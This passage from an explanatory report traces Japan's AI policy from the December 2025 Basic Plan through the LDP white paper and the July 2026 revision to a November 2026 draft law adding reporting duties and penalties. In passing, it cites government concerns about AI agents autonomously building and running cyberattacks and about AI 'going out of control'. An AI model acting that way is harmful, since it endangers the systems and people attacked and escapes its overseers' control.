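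The government's summary of the draft Basic Plan also promised cooperation with the Global South, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The lawmakers wanted AISI at the centre of an international network that would include the Global South. Part of the motive was commercial, or at least promotional. They hoped the network and a summit would spread Japan's "trustworthy AI" around the world, and the government's summary presented trustworthy AI as a Japanese strength. Countries that adopt Japanese testing methods may accept Japanese products more readily, although neither document gives an example.

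The lawmakers wrote in the introduction to their proposal that they wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon, but in the formal request they asked the government only to consider it. There is no clear sign that Japan has since secured one.

Takaichi called for closer international cooperation on AI at a meeting hosted by France, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a news report of 10 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, adds that she called for better regulation of AI systems but did not sign the closing document. Governments decline to sign such texts for many reasons, including details of wording, so this does not prove that Japan opposes international rules. Still, not signing fits poorly with the Basic Plan, which has a section called "Leading AI Governance".

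### Do promotion and safety support each other?

The lawmakers and the government both argue that safety makes people more willing to use AI. At the meeting in autumn 2025, the minister called the Basic Plan and the new guideline the key to easing public worry and so increasing AI use. AI White Paper 2.0 links safety and use less directly. In it, the Liberal Democratic Party argues that nations will rise or fall depending on how fast, broadly and safely they rebuild society around AI.

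The survey figures in the government's overview of the AI bill offer limited support for the lawmakers' argument. Of the four countries compared, Japan had both the least confidence in current rules and the lowest use of generative AI. The pattern is weaker among the other three, since Germans were more confident in the rules than Americans but used generative AI less. The figures also come from two separate surveys, and people may come to trust AI because they use it.

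Even if trust raises use, voluntary testing may not be the best way to build it. The Japanese respondents were worried about the rules, and most wanted regulation, but a test that developers can refuse does not change the rules. It may reassure people about the companies that take part, but these are likely to be the more careful ones.

The British experience supports both sides. The UK institute has found real flaws without any legal power to demand models, so voluntary testing can work. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this approach is under threat because it depends on the goodwill of the leading companies. The American government can also restrict access. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access to new models after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest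 US AI models*. Japan cannot take access for granted if such doubts can arise even for a close American ally with an established institute.

Japan has some leverage as a customer. The government runs Gennai for 180,000 employees, and it could buy only models that AISI has tested, though the lawmakers did not ask for this in December 2025. Such a requirement would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate without a new law, but a company that did not want government business could still refuse. The enforceable duties in the Cabinet Office working group's 2026 outline would go further, but AISI would still need people who can run the tests.

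## How has the strategy changed since the Act passed?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the Japanese government adopted an AI Basic Plan, replaced it after less than seven months, and began drafting the penalties that the AI Promotion Act lacks. The government's main aim was still to get people and companies using AI, but ministers began planning for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Ministers also became less confident that AI companies would cooperate voluntarily.

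### The first Basic Plan, December 2025

The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, almost four months after the Act came fully into force. The plan divides the government's work into four policies:

- "Adopt AI" covers use by ministries, local authorities and companies, in fields from long-term care to shipbuilding.
- "Create AI" covers research, data, chips, data centres and their power supply, with an emphasis on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.
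- "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" covers governance at home and abroad.
- "Collaborate with AI" covers jobs, skills and the division of work between people and machines.

In the plan, Japan's Cabinet Office described slow adoption as a major bottleneck for AI development in Japan. The government therefore wanted people to start using AI first, and developers to then build products for the problems that came up. The weakness of this approach is that using AI also helps whoever supplies it, and in late 2025 even the government's own service, Gennai, ran on American models.

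The plan has no numerical target for AI use, as Hirano later complained. Its long-term goal for the public sector is for all ministry staff, including those in regional branches, to "tangibly experience improved work quality", which would be hard to check. For private investment, it lists tax breaks, policies for small firms and the 2022 economic security law as tools, but attaches no sum to them.

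The plan adopted the "AI-friendly" aim, which the Cabinet Office had already used to sum up the Act, and added "Trustworthy AI" as the means of achieving it. It lists risks including false answers, discrimination and cyberattacks, but the government presented them largely as causes of public anxiety that had to be eased before people would try AI.

The legal changes the plan did propose were mostly meant to make AI easier to build and use. Ministries were to review existing regulations. The privacy regulator was to reconsider when developers need people's consent to use their data, and to aim for an early bill.

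### AI White Paper 2.0, May 2026

Five months later, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper 2.0, dated 19 May 2026, argued that extending the old strategy was "no longer sufficient" because agents had turned AI from a tool that answers questions into one that accomplishes objectives. It proposed a new national goal, an "AI-driven nation", in which every organisation redesigns its work on the assumption that AI exists. The paper calls this process AI transformation, or AX.

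The paper describes three shifts in thinking. The first is from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". Sovereign AI usually means that a country owns a general-purpose model. The lawmakers thought this too narrow, because a country with its own model can still depend on others for chips, cloud services or electricity. They wanted Japan to control the whole supply chain in the areas where it matters most, which are defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. In those areas, they thought Japan should be able to switch suppliers and keep running through a disruption. Elsewhere, it should use the best technology available, whatever its origin.

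This updates the party's 2023 advice, which was to build on foreign models while developing skills at home. The lawmakers also wanted to give Japan bargaining power by having other countries depend on it for chip-making equipment, wafers and industrial robots, where it is strong. This leverage is a sensible hedge against losing one supplier, but it is less useful if the American government restricts several at once, since Japan would have much to lose by using it against its main ally.

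For industry, the lawmakers favour physical AI and "vertical AI" (models that specialise in one field). Both would learn from the know-how of Japanese factories, hospitals and care homes. But this data is scattered across companies, which worry about privacy law and trade secrets. The paper also calls for rules on liability, certification and insurance for machines that AI controls.

The second shift is from asking what AI can do to asking what only humans can do. The lawmakers defined the human role by responsibility as well as ability. Even where a machine performs a task well, they wanted society to decide which values and decisions people must answer for. They acknowledged the harms, listing unemployment, unstable wages and wider gaps between regions. They wanted retraining and stronger safety nets prepared in advance, and warned that AX could not succeed across society without them.

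The third shift, from the amount of regulation to the design of trust, contains the party's position on oversight. The white paper says that regulation alone cannot make increasingly powerful AI safe, and proposes combining rules with technical controls, such as model evaluation and audits, and better knowledge among users. It calls the Act "a starting point, not a destination". MLex summarised the paper as a proposal for stronger oversight alongside innovation, but the chapters on the three shifts name no new duty for developers. Those chapters also give no funding figures or usage targets, so it is unclear how anyone would judge whether Japan had become AI-driven.

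The Digital Agency's notice of the 2025 package covered data, AI implementation and skills, and all three reappear in 2026. The lawmakers dropped "AI-friendly" as the headline goal and mentioned it only as the slogan of the previous three years. The sections on employment and on agents are much broader than anything in the 2025 notice. The lawmakers pointed out that agents were starting to place orders and make contracts under laws that assume a human applicant, so Japan would have to revisit identity checks, liability, tax and social security.

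### The revised plan of July 2026

The government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan in June. Jiji Press attributed the early revision to rapid advances in AI, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Jiji added that the government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it warned of AI-driven cyberattacks.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in its comments of 23 June that the consultation lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. It said it had made the same complaint about the government's guideline on the appropriate use of AI.

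The final text, the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), keeps the first plan's four policies and three principles. It adds a fourth principle, "Trial, learning and iteration", under which organisations should try things without expecting to be infallible or waiting for a precedent. The plan also admits that Japan's gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment "had in fact widened by 2025".

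Much of the new language matches the party's paper, including AX, AI sovereignty, vertical AI and physical AI, which are all central to the plan. In English translation, both documents use the same words to warn against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". This is far better evidence of party influence than exists for the 2025 package, but it does not show who wrote the ideas first. Officials and lawmakers talk to each other while drafting, and the government's draft came out only about a month after the white paper. The government also kept the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", a slogan the lawmakers had moved on from.

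The plan describes more specific risks than the government had in December. These include unauthorised use of people's likenesses and voices, emotional dependence on AI, and uncertainty about who is responsible for what an agent does. The plan also describes agents that could find a weakness in a computer system, then build, carry out and revise an attack without help. The government's response is "responsible agile governance", which combines law, controls built into the technology and better management inside organisations. The plan also commits ministries to reviewing their systems, "including those under the AI Act".

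### From review to penalties

By October the government was pursuing the review on two tracks, one of which concerns rules that hinder AI. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, chaired the first meeting of a council on AI and digital reform, which plans an interim summary by the end of the year, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. On 24 November an expert panel discussed how much AI may do of the work reserved for licensed professionals. It also discussed who is liable for a contract that an AI agent makes, a point the lawmakers had raised. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the example of an agent that orders more than its owner's budget allows.

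The other track concerns dangerous AI. A Cabinet Office working group on the legal system first met on 28 October. Its seven members include Okada and Ikegai, who had helped present the 2024 outline, which included reporting duties that the Act left out. Shiozaki, formerly executive director of the party's AI project team, opened the meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office. He said arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough, a view close to the white paper's third shift.

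On 9 November, at the AI security conference that France hosted, Prime Minister Takaichi said Japan would go ahead with a review of "related systems including the AI Act", according to the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa. The working group had already started work on the review twelve days earlier.

Two days after her speech, the group's secretariat presented its draft. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which worked from the Cabinet Office's meeting papers, the officials divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into a specified group and all others. They saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four combinations, highly capable AI that poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

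The officials prioritized companies that provide AI as a service, because industry-specific laws already cover many users. A provider above the threshold would have to take safety measures against the specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend further measures and, if necessary, issue an order with a penalty for disobedience.

A fuller outline followed on 18 November. It limits the specified risks to misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and to unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. It also distinguishes the reports companies must make when serious harm occurs from those the government can demand. The table compares the outline with the current law.

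| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Guidelines only | Legal duty for providers of highly capable AI |
| Information | The government investigates and companies are supposed to cooperate | Companies must report serious harm and answer government requests |
| Instructions to companies | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying the government |
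| AISI | No role in enforcing duties | A larger role, not yet defined |

Under this law, a company would be penalised only for failing to report or for ignoring the government, not for poor safety measures alone. The officials chose this design because they did not want to regulate AI development or use itself. As a result, a careless company could cause a serious incident, report it promptly and face no penalty under the law.

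The rules would cover foreign providers if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent. A company that only builds another firm's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties, or none, because the original provider is better able to control the model.

The threshold is the hardest part to write. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, while California and other American states use 10^26. One member of the Japanese group argued that the law should also include a measure of ability, because the computing power needed for a given ability will fall. This is a good objection, but testing ability requires an institution that can do it, and AISI is still small. The outline gives no numerical threshold for computing power or ability.

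*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November and aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. It also reports a duty to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) relayed a Kyodo report that the bill is also a response to the threat of AI going out of control.

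*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, is the only available source of figures for the penalties. It reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Jiji's report has none of these details, so they need confirmation. If they are right, the maximum fine would be below California's $1 million and far below the EU's, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales. A leading AI company could easily afford the fine and might be more concerned about the inspections.

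### The dispute over soft law

Supporters of soft law argue first that guidance can keep up with the technology. In May 2024, the government's AI Strategy Team (2024) described guidelines for business as Japan's quick response to AI as a whole. But it left open whether the law should also regulate developers of the highest-risk systems.

This argument has some merit, since two ministries were able to start revising the list of risks in those guidelines without waiting for the Diet. They began in August 2026 and had a draft classification to discuss by late October, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The advantage in drafting is smaller than it looks, though, because the working group on the Act went from its first meeting to the outline of a bill in thirty days. Speed also has a drawback, as the officials revising the guidelines kept their papers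 for all three meetings private.

The second argument is that light rules attract developers. At the hearing on 11 November, Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules and any duties that apply before a model's release, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions accepted reporting only as far as necessary, and feared that rules that didn't cover foreign services would burden only domestic firms. These concerns about cost are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that soft law has brought investment to Japan. Although the Act is too recent to judge, the government had relied on soft law since 2019, and by its own account the investment gap was still widening in 2025. Capital, energy prices and the size of the Japanese-language market may matter more than regulation.

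Critics warned early that Japan might become isolated. In a February 2023 talk to businesses, the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe noted that the EU, the United States and Canada were all drafting AI laws, and asked whether Japan would go its own way (Sanbe, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*). That argument is now somewhat weaker. By May 2026, LDP lawmakers were describing the United States as a deregulating country, although California and some other states regulate frontier models.

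A more lasting criticism is that guidance leaves people without a remedy. On 18 August 2026 an expert panel approved the government's draft principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles are meant to make these companies more open amid growing concern about copyright, but they are not legally binding and carry no penalties. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, called them toothless and said they left the protection of rights behind. The newspaper opposes the government, but it is right about the lack of enforcement.

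The government's November outline records that some companies refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16 of the Act. This is the most damaging evidence against the hope that companies would comply to protect their reputations, although outsiders cannot tell how serious the refusals were because the outline does not name the companies or say what the government was investigating. Members of the working group also noted that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, which makes it a poor basis for demanding information about a danger before it causes harm.

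Some who might have opposed new legislation supported it. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were insufficient, and backed binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted one report to satisfy several countries, and asked Japan to count submissions to the Hiroshima AI Process towards its reporting requirements. In June, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council (2026) had argued that modernising the rules for AI should include adding or tightening them where the risk justified it.

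In the 2026 draft, officials accept the critics' point that the government cannot depend on goodwill when it needs information about a possible catastrophe, but they apply it only to a small number of companies and the gravest dangers. They also wrote that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change and that a single law covering all AI risks would be inappropriate. Their proposal is close to what the LDP's project team requested in April 2024, which was minimal binding rules for the riskiest models. Existing laws and voluntary guidance would still cover copyright, discrimination and false information, so the bill would give no new protection to an illustrator who objects to the August principles.
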